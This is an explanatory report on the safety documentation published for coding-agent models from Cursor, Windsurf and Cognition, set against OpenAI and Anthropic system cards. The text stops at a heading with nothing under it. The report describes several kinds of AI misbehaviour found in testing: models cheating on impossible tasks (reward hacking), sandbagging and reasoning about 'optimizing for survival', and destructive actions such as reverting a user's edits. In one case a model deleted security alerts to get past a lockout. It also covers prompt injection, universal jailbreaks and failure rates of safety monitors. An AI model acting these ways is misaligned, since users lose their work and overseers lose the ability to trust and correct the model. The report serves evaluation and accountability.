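# Safety documentation for coding agents: what Cursor, Windsurf and Cognition published with their own models

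## Why coding-tool companies release their own models, and what gets published with them

A coding agent is a program that carries out requests written in ordinary language, such as "fix this bug", in a software project. It reads the files, changes some of them, runs the code and fixes what broke. Some companies' main product is a coding agent or an editor that contains one. The best known of these coding-tool companies are Cursor (legally Anysphere), Windsurf, and Cognition, which sells an agent named Devin and now owns Windsurf.

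Coding-tool companies first ran their products on language models from frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the most capable general models from scratch. Since May 2025 they have also released their own models, most of them made by further training an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone may download. When a frontier developer releases a major model, it normally also publishes a system card, a document that reports risk evaluations, safeguards and known failures. Coding-tool companies have no established practice of doing this, and customers may not be able to learn from the published material how the companies' agents fail.

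### How a coding agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, the harness, turns some of that text into actions. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) has a compact definition. The agent starts with an environment, meaning a codebase and an isolated container in which code can run, and a prompt *x* that states the task. It then takes actions *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on. Each action calls one or more tools and brings back a response *y*: the contents of a file, say, or an error message. The model draws action number *i* from the distribution

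π_θ(*aᵢ* | *x*, *a*₁, *y*₁, …, *aᵢ*₋₁, *yᵢ*₋₁)

which gives the probability of each possible next action, given the task and everything the agent has done and seen so far. The symbol θ stands for the model's parameters. One complete attempt is a rollout, and its result is the state of the files at the end.

Composer 2, Cursor's model of March 2026, has only a few tools, which let it read and edit files, run shell commands, and search the codebase and the web. The shell is the main concern because its commands are instructions to the operating system. An agent that can run the tests can also delete a directory or send a file to a stranger, unless the harness or the container stops it. The *y* terms in the formula create a different risk because they are often text that the user did not write, and each one influences the agent's next choice. An attacker can plant instructions in a web page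 or a code comment and hope that the agent follows them, an attack known as prompt injection.

Coding agents take many steps to finish a task. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports how many steps its models took on FrontierCode 1.1 Main, a set of 100 programming tasks that Cognition built. SWE-2 at medium effort averaged 53 steps per task, and the older SWE-1.7 averaged 127. Cognition sorts the steps into exploring, planning, editing, building, running tests, saving the work and writing a final message. SWE-2 made its first real edit after a median of 18 steps and SWE-1.7 after 48, very roughly a third of the way through their runs. When the record of a run gets too long for Composer 2 to take in at once, the model writes itself a summary and continues from that.

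### From base model to product model

Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor chose the model based on how well it predicted the company's own code, what it knew about programming, how well it kept track of changing state, and how fast it ran. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them at a time.

Next came continued pretraining, in which the base model goes on learning to predict the next fragment of text (a token), but on a mix that is mostly code. Cursor used most of the computing power on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then moved to 256,000 so that the model could handle long inputs, and finished with a short round of supervised training on coding tasks. To test whether this stage improves the results of later training, Cursor tried the recipe on a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, with three different amounts of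 computing power, then gave all three versions the same reinforcement learning. The versions that were better at predicting code also earned more reward.

The model learns to act during reinforcement learning (RL). Cursor picks a problem, has the model attempt it several times, scores each attempt and adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. The attempts run in copies of the product. Each codebase has its own virtual machine with tools that closely match the customer's version. These tools connect to a duplicate of Cursor's servers, and a proxy filters internet traffic. The score depends mainly on whether the code is correct, concise and follows good engineering practice. Cursor added smaller rewards for style and communication, and penalties for behavior such as leaving a to-do list unfinished.

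The companies also train thrift into the model. Cognition gave SWE-2 the reward

*R* = *S* − λₑ*C*

where *S* is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed, *C* is what the attempt cost, and λₑ is a price that Cognition sets separately for each effort level *e*. Every extra dollar hurts equally. Cursor used a curve for Composer 2:

((1 + *kx*)^(1−*q*) − 1) / (*k*(1 − *q*))

Here *x* is a weighted total of the tokens, tool calls and turns in an attempt, while *k* and *q* control how sharply the curve bends. The slope of the curve is (1 + *kx*)^(−*q*), so when *k* and *q* are positive, each additional unit of effort adds a smaller penalty than the one before. This trains the model to finish easy requests quickly, with less pressure to stop early on hard ones.

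Not every company takes every step. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) describes the model as "pure reinforcement learning on Kimi K3", a later and larger Moonshot model. Cognition first added continued pretraining before RL with SWE-2 Flash, a small model built on Inkling-Small from the American company Thinking Machines. *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026) says this stage used a few trillion tokens of scientific articles, blogs, code and other text.

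This further training changes the base model substantially. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, Cursor's own test, while its base model, Kimi K2.5, scored 36.0%. Cursor says on the product page for the successor, Composer 2.5, that 85% of the computing power went into additional training and RL. Some of the change directly affects risk. Cognition deliberately trained SWE-2 Flash on security work, and its score on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities, rose from 11.3% to 34.8%. If Thinking Machines ran hacking tests on the base model, Inkling-Small, it tested a model that scored about a third as high as SWE-2 Flash.

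Training can also continue after launch. Cursor says on the same product page that it gives users new versions of Composer, uses their interactions as a reward signal and ships an improved version several times a day. A test result from launch day may therefore describe a version that nobody is using a month later.

### Why the companies go to the trouble

Price is the clearest reason. Composer 2.5 costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. Cognition reports that SWE-2 scored 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1 Main, against 50.9% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, at 64% lower cost. Cognition made that comparison on its own benchmark, but buyers do seem to respond to cheap models. Cognition wrote in its 2026 funding announcement, *More Devins in More Places*, that SWE-1.6 had become the most used model in Windsurf and that customers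 liked its cost and speed.

Speed matters because programmers lose focus while waiting for the agent. Cursor's *Composer*, the launch post for its first agent model, claims frontier-level results at four times the speed of similar models. Cursor says it built the model because developers often want the smartest model they can still use interactively. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) advertises 1,000 tokens per second on hardware from the chip company Cerebras.

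Coding-tool companies are also in the awkward position of buying models from their rivals. OpenAI sells the coding agent Codex and Anthropic sells Claude Code, so both are suppliers and competitors to Cognition, according to UA.News' *Cognition startup unveils Devin Bots tool for managing AI agents*, which relays a report in Fortune. This arrangement can put a company's access to models at risk. OpenAI planned to cut off Cursor's access on 12 November 2026, about three months after SpaceX bought Cursor, but that day granted a temporary extension with no stated end, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

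Training their own models reduces this dependence but doesn't end it, because the companies still rely on others for base models and machines. Exame's *Startup de IA que escreve código dobra receita em 4 meses* (2026) cites reports that Cognition rents a cluster of Nvidia servers for hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and that investors attribute Cursor's sale largely to a shortage of computing capacity. In May 2026 Cursor announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, which would let it stop building on another developer's base model.

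### The releases

| Date | Model | Company |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | SWE-1 | Windsurf |
| 29 October 2025 | Composer 1 | Cursor |
| October 2025 | SWE-1.5 | Cognition |
| 9 February 2026 | Composer 1.5 | Cursor |
| 19 March 2026 | Composer 2 | Cursor |
| 7 April 2026 | SWE-1.6 | Cognition |
| May 2026 | Composer 2.5 | Cursor |
| 8 July 2026 | SWE-1.7 | Cognition |
| July 2026 | Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI |
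| 10 September 2026 | SWE-2 | Cognition |
| 4 November 2026 | SWE-2 Flash | Cognition |
| 24 November 2026 | SWE-2.1 | Cognition |

The dates for Composer 1 and Composer 2 come from Bloomberg's *AI Coding Leader Cursor Says New Agent Fields Tougher Tasks* (2025) and *AI Coding Startup Cursor Plans New Model to Rival Anthropic* (2026). The date for Composer 1.5 comes from TestingCatalog's *Cursor launches Composer 1.5 with upgrades for complex tasks* (2026). Cognition's *Research* page gives the date for SWE-1.6, which the company had previewed on 1 March. The table leaves out SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini, two small models Cognition trained only to find relevant code for a larger agent.

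Cognition bought Windsurf in July 2025, between the releases of SWE-1 and SWE-1.5. The Cursor editor became Grok Build on 30 November 2026, though "Cursor" is still the clearer name for the company that made the Composer models. It is uncertain whether the Composer line will continue. A search on 4 December 2026 found no Composer 3 release. In the user forum thread *Please release Composer 3 soon*, a reply on Cursor's behalf promised continued support for Composer 2.5 and new models of its size.

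### Four kinds of document

Suppose a bank is considering letting one of these agents work on its code, and its security team wants to know what the agent does when a file contains planted instructions.

The bank's team will probably find the launch post first. This is the company's web announcement, which describes what is new and why people should want it. The Composer 2 post takes three minutes to read and includes a price and a benchmark table. A technical report describes how the company built the model and how well it performs. Cursor published one alongside Composer 2, and it is detailed enough to cover the number formats used in the arithmetic. The team could also learn from it how Cursor isolates its training machines, which is useful, but a technical report need not include any test of what the finished agent does under attack.

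Product documentation is for people who already use the product. It covers the available models and their prices, the settings, and which commands need human approval. A team can use it to learn how to limit the damage from an attack. Attack success rates belong in the system card, where a developer reports what harms it tested for, what it found and what it did about them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), for a coding model, has chapters on jailbreaks, the agent's sandbox and its network access. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes tests for reward hacking and sabotage.

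In practice, these kinds of document overlap. The SWE-1.7 launch post doubles as a technical report, with named authors and derivations. Cursor's launch post for Composer 2.5 describes cases of reward hacking, in which the model scored well by exploiting a flaw in the task. Cognition's post for SWE-2.1 discusses safeguards against misuse and a test in which the model tries to break out of its training sandbox. A company that hasn't published a "system card" may therefore still have disclosed information about risk. Whether the bank's team can find an answer to its question matters more than the label of the document that contains it.

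Outsiders have limited means of testing these models themselves. On the day Composer 1 came out, the programmer Willison (2025) could find no way to call it from his own software and had to test it through the chat panel in Cursor's editor, which makes large, repeatable experiments harder. Cognition is withholding the parameters of SWE-2 Flash because of the risk of cyberattacks, and plans to share them with selected partners and researchers. This precaution is reasonable, but until Cognition shares them, outsiders depend more heavily on what it publishes.

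### What it takes to say that something is missing

The claim that Cognition has published no system card is only as reliable as the search behind it. A risk evaluation might be in the launch post, the product documentation, the company's trust or legal pages, or a paper on arXiv, the preprint server where Cursor posted its report on Composer 2. Any such claim therefore needs to include the places searched and the date of the search, and it covers only those places.

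A web search on 4 December 2026 found no system card from Cognition. The search did not cover the documentation, trust pages or legal pages of Cognition or Cursor. A Cognition card could therefore still exist, though none was easy to find, and the search cannot support any claim about what Cursor left unpublished.

A search of all those places can still miss claims about risk made on social media. The day after it launched SWE-1.7, Cognition wrote on X that the base model, Kimi K2.7, had completed 87% of tasks that other models refuse over human-rights concerns. Cognition said it had trained SWE-1.7 "specifically on trustworthiness" in response.

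## What frontier developers report about their coding agents

The bank's security team would learn more if it were buying from a frontier developer. OpenAI and Anthropic both test how their models behave as coding agents and publish many of the results, including some unflattering ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) covers a model made for coding and appeared on the model's launch day, 5 February. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also appeared on launch day, 22 September, and covers a general model that Anthropic tested in its coding agent, Claude Code, among other settings.

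Neither is a perfect model to copy. OpenAI's card has no prompt-injection score, and prompt injection is exactly what the bank asked about.

### Dangerous capabilities and the lines drawn for them

OpenAI judges its models by its Preparedness Framework, which names a few kinds of severe harm and sets capability levels for each. In cybersecurity, a model counts as "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI applies extra safeguards to models rated High.

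OpenAI uses three tests to see how close a model is:

- **Capture the flag.** The model must break into a program or machine to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI now uses only puzzles at a professional level.
- **CVE-Bench.** The model attacks web applications that contain real vulnerabilities. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges and withheld both the source code and any description of the flaw.
- **Cyber Range.** The model has to chain several exploits together to reach a goal in an emulated network.

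GPT-5.3-Codex matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on the puzzles and scored slightly higher on CVE-Bench, 90% to 87%. It improved most on Cyber Range, passing 12 of 15 scenarios (80%), up from 8. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 tries, so GPT-5.3-Codex may still fail most of its attempts.

With these results, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to exceed OpenAI's threshold on all three tests. OpenAI doesn't think this proves that the model deserves a High rating, because the puzzles follow scripted attack paths and nobody is defending the emulated network. It applied the High safeguards anyway because it could no longer rule the rating out. This rule is sensible because uncertainty leads to more caution.

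Irregular, an outside security company, found a smaller improvement. On its simulated network attacks, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 100% for the general model GPT-5.2-thinking. GPT-5.3-Codex did slightly worse than both at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and about the same at evading detection. It solved nothing in CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage attacks. Irregular ran the older models in a different harness, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Even so, Irregular didn't find the clear lead over GPT-5.2-thinking that the Cyber Range results alone would suggest.

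The card also covers biology, which is relevant because a coding model can still answer questions about viruses. GPT-5.3-Codex beat the median expert score of 22.1% on 350 virology troubleshooting questions, but scored below the expert median of 42% on repairing faulty lab protocols. OpenAI treats it as High in biology, like the other models in the GPT-5 series.

In the last category, AI self-improvement, OpenAI did rule out a High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex. High here means roughly the ability of a good mid-career research engineer. One of OpenAI's tests uses 20 real problems that each took an OpenAI team more than a day to solve, and GPT-5.3-Codex did slightly worse on them than GPT-5.2-Codex.

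Anthropic's equivalent policy is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) but not with novel ones (CB-2). On AI research, it concludes that the model is still far from replacing its scientists and engineers. It also reports that its internal measures show no sustained doubling in the pace of development that could be due to AI.

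Some of this reasoning relies on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 differs only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in biology and shares several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. To check the argument, a reader also needs Anthropic's earlier *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These are one model with two levels of safeguards, and Fable 5.1 is the version for general use.

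### Safeguards and how often they fail

OpenAI trains GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse harmful hacking requests. A fast classifier monitors traffic for conversations about cybersecurity, and a second model decides whether their content is dangerous. OpenAI also tracks suspicious accounts and asks frequent users of the riskiest functions to verify their identity.

This part of the card is valuable because OpenAI reports how badly the monitor can perform. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the second model caught 77.8% of the user prompts it should have caught and 88.8% of the responses. Only 24.1% of the responses it flagged should have been flagged. OpenAI accepts the false alarms in order to catch more attacks, but acknowledges that they could make real attacks harder to spot and delay a human reviewer.

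OpenAI then had people attack the monitor for 3,526 hours. They found six universal jailbreaks, tricks that reliably got forbidden output on all six test requests. They also confirmed 132 cases in which the monitor failed to block something it should have. The UK government's AI Security Institute built its own universal jailbreak in about ten hours. With up to 200 tries per request, that jailbreak succeeded on 77.8% of OpenAI's test set.

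OpenAI released the model despite these jailbreaks. It argues that they are hard to find, that it can still detect and ban people who use them, and that it can patch any that become public. Ten hours of expert work seems like a weak barrier, so readers may disagree, but they can judge this for themselves because OpenAI published the figure.

The testers spent those 3,526 hours attacking the monitor on GPT-5.2-thinking and GPT-5.2-Codex, not on the newer model. OpenAI thinks the newer model would probably not change the results much.

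Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5's cyber safeguards enforce the same policy as those on Opus 5. It temporarily widened its margin against jailbreaks while it works on its classifiers' false alarms, and it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8, and has added a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before they run. This classifier is the most relevant safeguard for the bank because it could stop a bad command even after the model has generated it.

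### What the agent does inside a customer's project

Most of the tests so far involve malicious users. Most of a bank's users are honest, and the bank worries about what the agent will do to them.

**Prompt injection.** Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it uses in production, so the results reflect the model's own behavior. The model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test Anthropic reports. Anthropic also discloses that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, and that in at least some circumstances it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions.

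The GPT-5.3-Codex card deals with prompt injection only through the sandbox, the closed environment in which the agent runs. By default, the agent has no network access and can edit only the current workspace. These restrictions limit what a successful attack can do, but they don't show how often attacks succeed, and users can loosen both. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published a month later, has a section on prompt injection, so the lack of one in the earlier card doesn't seem to reflect a settled policy.

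**Destructive actions.** The most useful coding test in the GPT-5.3-Codex card covers destructive actions. OpenAI developed it after noticing that its Codex models were more likely to attempt such actions when they came across changes the user had made while the agent was working. For instance, an agent might revert the user's edits because they conflict with its own. Even an innocent instruction like "clean the folder" can lead an agent to run a command that permanently deletes files.

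OpenAI responded by adding a simulated user to reinforcement learning. The simulated user made conflicting edits while the model worked, and OpenAI rewarded the model for leaving them alone. OpenAI then built a test of whether the model preserves such edits and avoids destructive actions. Scores rose from 66% to 76% across earlier Codex models, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored higher still. At 76%, an agent fails about one test in four. The test presumably concentrates on difficult situations, so the failure rate in ordinary work should be lower, but backups still matter.

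Anthropic has also tested its models for destructive actions. *Claude Code*, an unofficial summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test in which a model continued from partway through records of earlier coding sessions that contained destructive actions. Another language model judged whether its next action was destructive. Opus 4.6 acted destructively about 40% of the time when it continued its own sessions, and Mythos Preview acted destructively much less often. In a separate test of destructive actions, the failure rate fell from 25.0% for Opus 4.5 to 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, from the same unofficial summary.

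Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) claims that the model is much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to overstep the boundaries it has been given.

**Reward hacking.** Anthropic's most telling coding test uses impossible tasks. The model gets tools like those in Claude Code and a programming problem that has no legitimate solution. It can admit that it is stuck, or it can cheat, for example by writing code that satisfies the tests without doing the job. According to *Claude Code*, the results were:

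| Model | Cheated with no warning | Cheated when told not to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |

Telling the model not to cheat helps, but Mythos Preview still cheated one time in five, so an instruction alone doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic broadened its alignment tests for Opus 5.5 and again included impossible tasks.

The GPT-5.3-Codex card has no section on reward hacking, though it describes something close to it. In one Cyber Range scenario, the model set off so many alarms that the system locked it out of the prize. It then found a key in a log file, used it to get into the alarm system, deleted the alerts and took the prize. After OpenAI closed the gap, the model kept trying similar things without success. OpenAI describes this as "realistic but unintended tradecraft", which is fair in a hacking evaluation, but the same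 behavior would be alarming in an agent asked only to make the tests pass.

It can be hard to decide what counts as cheating. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi quotes Anthropic on a benchmark that marked the model down for helping a customer in a way the designers hadn't foreseen. Anthropic was pleased with the solution but conceded that the same behavior could count as reward hacking elsewhere. A useful system card therefore has to describe the behavior as well as report how often it occurs.

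**Honesty about finished work.** A coding agent ends with a message about what it did, and a programmer may read nothing else. OpenAI's card includes no test of whether those messages are true. The closest evidence is from Apollo Research, an outside group that looks for deception. Apollo measured how often GPT-5.3-Codex hides or misrepresents information that a user would consider important, and the rate was low but above zero. It also found that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed in question-and-answer tests, and in some cases reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

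Anthropic reports its best result so far with Opus 5.5 on an automated audit that puts the model through thousands of simulated scenarios. The overall score doesn't measure how often the agent's final message to a programmer is wrong. The impossible tasks come closer to measuring this, because an agent that cheats on one and then reports success has misled its user.

### What outside testers add

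OpenAI gave early access to Irregular, Apollo, the UK institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The US center used GPT-5.3-Codex to find new bugs in real software. The model was still making progress after tens of hours and 50 million tokens of work, which suggests that a short test could underestimate it. Apollo tested sabotage by instructing the model to damage another AI model, for instance by planting a backdoor. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. The test measured how well the model could carry out sabotage when explicitly told to, in a simple setting where nobody was watching for it, so the score doesn't show that the model would do this to a customer.

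Anthropic's outside testers for Opus 5.5 included METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR (2026) had ten business days of access and ran five tasks, including a constrained competition to train a small language model quickly. It wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, or whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. The evaluation is serious, but it wouldn't help the bank much. METR also states that it didn't try to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or assess the model's alignment.

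METR also discloses that it worked unpaid and wrote the first draft of its summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. The company under evaluation therefore had a role in the wording, though this doesn't make the findings wrong.

### Seven pages for GPT-5-Codex

A long safety report for every release may be impractical for a company that has modified an existing model, and OpenAI uses a shorter format for such releases. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) covers GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 with further training for coding, in seven pages. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) used the same format for GPT-5.2-Codex that December.

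The GPT-5-Codex addendum relies on the main card for biology, where OpenAI kept the High rating and the same safeguards. In cybersecurity, it reports that the new model improved significantly but remained below High. It also includes results on risks specific to coding. GPT-5-Codex refused every request in a set of malware cases compiled by OpenAI's policy experts, while codex-1, an earlier coding model, refused 98%.

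The addendum also reports a prompt-injection score, which the later GPT-5.3-Codex card lacks. OpenAI wrote a test for the Codex environment in which attacks tried to make the model abandon its task or carry out a planted action later, such as giving "HACKED!" as its final answer. GPT-5-Codex ignored 98% of the attacks.

That sounds reassuring until an attacker tries more than once. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

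1 − 0.98ⁿ

which passes one half at 35 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from failures could do better than this. The harmless "HACKED!" instruction may also be easier or harder to resist than a plausible request to upload a file. Even so, one figure and two sentences about how OpenAI got it give the bank something to work with.

The short format works because OpenAI had already published a full card for GPT-5. A company that starts from someone else's model can't assume such a card exists.

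### How far to trust a card

The biggest weakness is that the developer writes the tests, runs most of them and decides what the results mean. It can also reinterpret its own rules. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI says its framework could be read as requiring safeguards for any internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. It says it meant this only for models that can also work autonomously for long periods, and admits that it has no robust test for such autonomy. The clarification may well be sincere, but it is uncomfortable that OpenAI narrowed the rule when it would first have applied.

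In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi objects that Anthropic could no longer use its usual tests to rule out a dangerous level of AI research ability, and went ahead on the basis of a staff survey. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi makes a similar complaint about a later model, saying that the autonomy tests are saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart. The complaint is fair, although asking the engineers who use the model every day is probably better than relying on a saturated test.

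Developers also use their own models in evaluations. OpenAI had GPT-5.2-thinking grade the jailbreaks its red teamers submitted. VentureBeat notes that Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug its evaluation infrastructure and analyze the results under time pressure. If a model has a blind spot, a closely related grader could share it. The practice will be hard to avoid as models take over more of the programming, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) already describes that model as "instrumental in creating itself".

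Cards also contain plain mistakes. OpenAI writes in the GPT-5.3-Codex card that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had solved a Cyber Range scenario named Leaked Token, but the card's own table lists GPT-5.2-Codex as the model that solved it. In the GPT-5-Codex addendum, OpenAI claims that the model beat the older o3 on every baseline safety test, but the table shows o3 ahead, 0.957 to 0.945, in the category for sexual content involving minors. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 corrects a one-million-token limit in one section to an unlimited token budget. These errors are small, and readers can catch the first two only because OpenAI published the tables, whereas a launch post that just calls a model "safe" gives them nothing to check.

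Length varies as well. Anthropic's cards are enormous, and thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, finds OpenAI's card for that model stingy by comparison.

Developers sometimes release a model without a system card or model card, and some models never get one. OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a model it promoted for coding, in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it wasn't a frontier model and so wouldn't get a separate one. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. It justified the delay by calling the release experimental. A coding-tool company could use the same excuses, calling its model too modest to need a card or its release a preview, while customers run the model on their real code.

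### Ten questions for the other cases

The following questions are based on the best parts of these cards, though no single card has to cover all of them well. They apply equally to launch posts and to formal cards such as SpaceXAI's for Grok 4.5. They don't address what the law requires a company to publish.

1. **Which version did the company test, and in which harness?** The answer should make clear whether customers get the same model with the same safeguards.
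2. **What did the company start from, and what did it train on?** Even broad categories help. For Opus 4.6, according to thezvi, Anthropic listed public and non-public data, data from customers who had opted in, and data that it generated itself.
3. **Which dangerous capabilities did it test after the last round of training?** For a coding model, cybersecurity is the obvious place to start.
4. **What result would have changed the release?** A score means much more if the company has committed to a threshold and to what happens above it.
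5. **How often does the agent obey planted instructions?** The company should give the number of attempts that the attacker had, and say whether extra safeguards were switched on.
6. **How often does it delete or overwrite work that it should have left alone?**
7. **How often does it cheat when it can't solve the task honestly?** An example or two would help the reader judge what the company counts as cheating.
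8. **Does its final message match what it did?** Skipped tests and unfinished parts matter most here.
9. **What stands between a bad decision by the model and actual damage, and how often does that fail?** This includes the sandbox, any monitor, and the settings that let a user turn them off.
10. **Who outside the company tested the model?** Readers also need to know how long the testers had, what they left out, and whether the company could edit their findings.

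## Windsurf and Cognition: the SWE models from SWE-1 to SWE-2

Windsurf released the first SWE (software engineering) model in May 2025, and Cognition has released the rest since buying the company. Cognition writes at length about how it trains these models, and its posts became more open over the following eighteen months. It now names the base models, and in November 2026 it published its first table of hacking scores for a full-size SWE model. The bank's question about planted instructions is harder to answer from these posts.

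### SWE-1 and the shared timeline

Windsurf's launch post, *SWE-1*, now appears under the name of its new owner, Cognition. Windsurf argued that other developers train coding models mainly on whether the final code compiles and passes a unit test. Programmers spend much of their day with work half finished, moving between an editor, a terminal and a browser. Windsurf therefore built SWE-1 around a "shared timeline", a single record of what the programmer and the agent do. In Windsurf's products, the timeline included edits, terminal output, browser previews, searches and copied text. A programmer could change a file by hand and type "continue", and the agent, Cascade, would carry on from the change.

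Windsurf doesn't say whether it trained SWE-1 on its customers' sessions. It credits its heavily used editor with the insight behind the model, and says that it can see at scale which steps a model completes with and without help. The omission is important because a bank's sessions, for example, contain its source code and whatever its programmers copied to the clipboard. Windsurf doesn't name a base model either.

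Windsurf ran two tests of its own. In the first, the model took over a half-finished session and responded to the user's next request. The score, from 0 to 10, combined a judge's ratings for helpfulness, efficiency and correctness with a measure of whether the model edited the right files. In the second, the model started from scratch, and its score combined the judge's score with the share of unit tests passed. SWE-1 came close to Anthropic's models on these tests but didn't match the best of them.

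The production experiments are more interesting. Windsurf assigned models to a share of its users without telling them which one they had, and kept each user on the same model to see whether they came back. It then measured two things:

- how many lines per day Cascade wrote that the user accepted and kept
- what percentage of all changes came from Cascade, in files that Cascade had edited at least once.

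A blind trial on real work is better evidence of usefulness than most benchmarks. But both measures tend to go up when the agent writes more code, and neither goes down when the user accepts code with a security hole. Windsurf also admits it "overfit" SWE-1 to the way its own users work with Cascade, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

A later side project gives some idea of how much that can matter. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug-finding model that Cognition trained with the company Applied Compute. It reports F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and reward a model for finding real bugs without raising false alarms. On data like its training data, SWE-check closed a gap of 0.09 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On unfamiliar data, it narrowed the gap from 0.49 to 0.29. A bank's old in-house code is probably closer to the unfamiliar data.

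### SWE-1.5 and its unnamed base

SWE-1.5 was much more ambitious. In *Introducing SWE-1.5*, Teo, Jha and colleagues describe it as a "frontier-size" model with hundreds of billions of parameters. It ran at up to 950 tokens per second, 13 times as fast as Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5.

Cognition says that it chose "a strong open-source model" as the base after careful testing, but it doesn't say which one. SWE-1.6 used the same base, so Cognition did not name the base of its main model from October 2025 until July 2026. Customers therefore couldn't look up who had made the base, what license it came with or whether anyone had tested it for dangerous capabilities.

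Cognition discloses more about the training tasks. It built the dataset by hand to reflect the work and programming languages it sees in Devin and Windsurf, and had senior engineers and open-source maintainers help design the environments. It graded the model's attempts using up to three methods: ordinary software tests, written criteria for code quality, and a second agent that tried out the finished product in a browser.

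Each of these graders can be fooled. Cognition's answer was "reward hardening", in which human experts look for ways to get a good grade without doing the job. After several rounds, Teo and colleagues had found many gaps in the ordinary tests and far fewer bad solutions passed, though they say the method needs more research. Hardening should make the model less likely to learn to cheat, but it doesn't measure how often the finished model cheats, and Cognition gives no figure for that.

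Cognition trained SWE-1.5 inside the Cascade harness and retrained the model when it changed the harness. As a result, the model did noticeably worse in other harnesses, partly because more of its tool calls failed. Safety test results from one harness might transfer to others just as poorly, which is why the first of the ten questions is about the harness.

### SWE-1.6 and the trouble with approvals

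*An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the most candid of these posts, describes an unfinished model. Cognition reports scaling up to about a hundred times as much computing power as it used for SWE-1.5. The preview scored 11% higher on SWE-Bench Pro, a public coding benchmark, and Cognition checked that none of the benchmark's code repositories appeared in its training tasks.

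The extra training also led to unwanted behavior. The model overthought, reasoned in loops and checked its work too often. It made the user wait for slow commands instead of running them in the background, and made tool calls one at a time when it could have made them in parallel.

It also learned to search the code with shell commands instead of the search tools Cognition had given it. Baronio and colleagues explain that shell commands are more flexible and let the model finish faster. But the commands are harder for a user to follow, and in Windsurf the user had to approve each one, about every 10 to 20 seconds.

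Cognition files all this under "Model UX", meaning what the model is like to use, but some of it is also a safety problem. Reinforcement learning had pushed the model towards a way of working that people find harder to check, presumably because the reward counted solved tasks and not how easily a person could follow the work. One approval every 15 seconds comes to 240 an hour, and users are unlikely to read the 200th command as carefully as the first. A frustrated user who turns approvals off removes the last human check on a bad command.

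For the finished model, Cognition restarted post-training from the same base and added a penalty for long attempts. *Introducing SWE 1.6* (Choudhury, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model looped far less, made more of its tool calls in parallel and relied less on the terminal. The penalty kept the number of turns flat during training, while the share of solved tasks stayed about the same.

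Cognition deserves credit for telling customers what was wrong with a model some of them were already using, explaining part of the cause and providing a fix a month later. It also argues on its research page that behavior matters because agents should be easy to correct, recover well from mistakes and "remain steerable as tasks become more complex", which is exactly what a security team wants. But the faults Cognition lists are ones that annoy users and waste their time. Neither SWE-1.6 post describes a test of whether the model overwrites a user's edits or stops when told to.

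### SWE-1.7, a named base and a test on human rights

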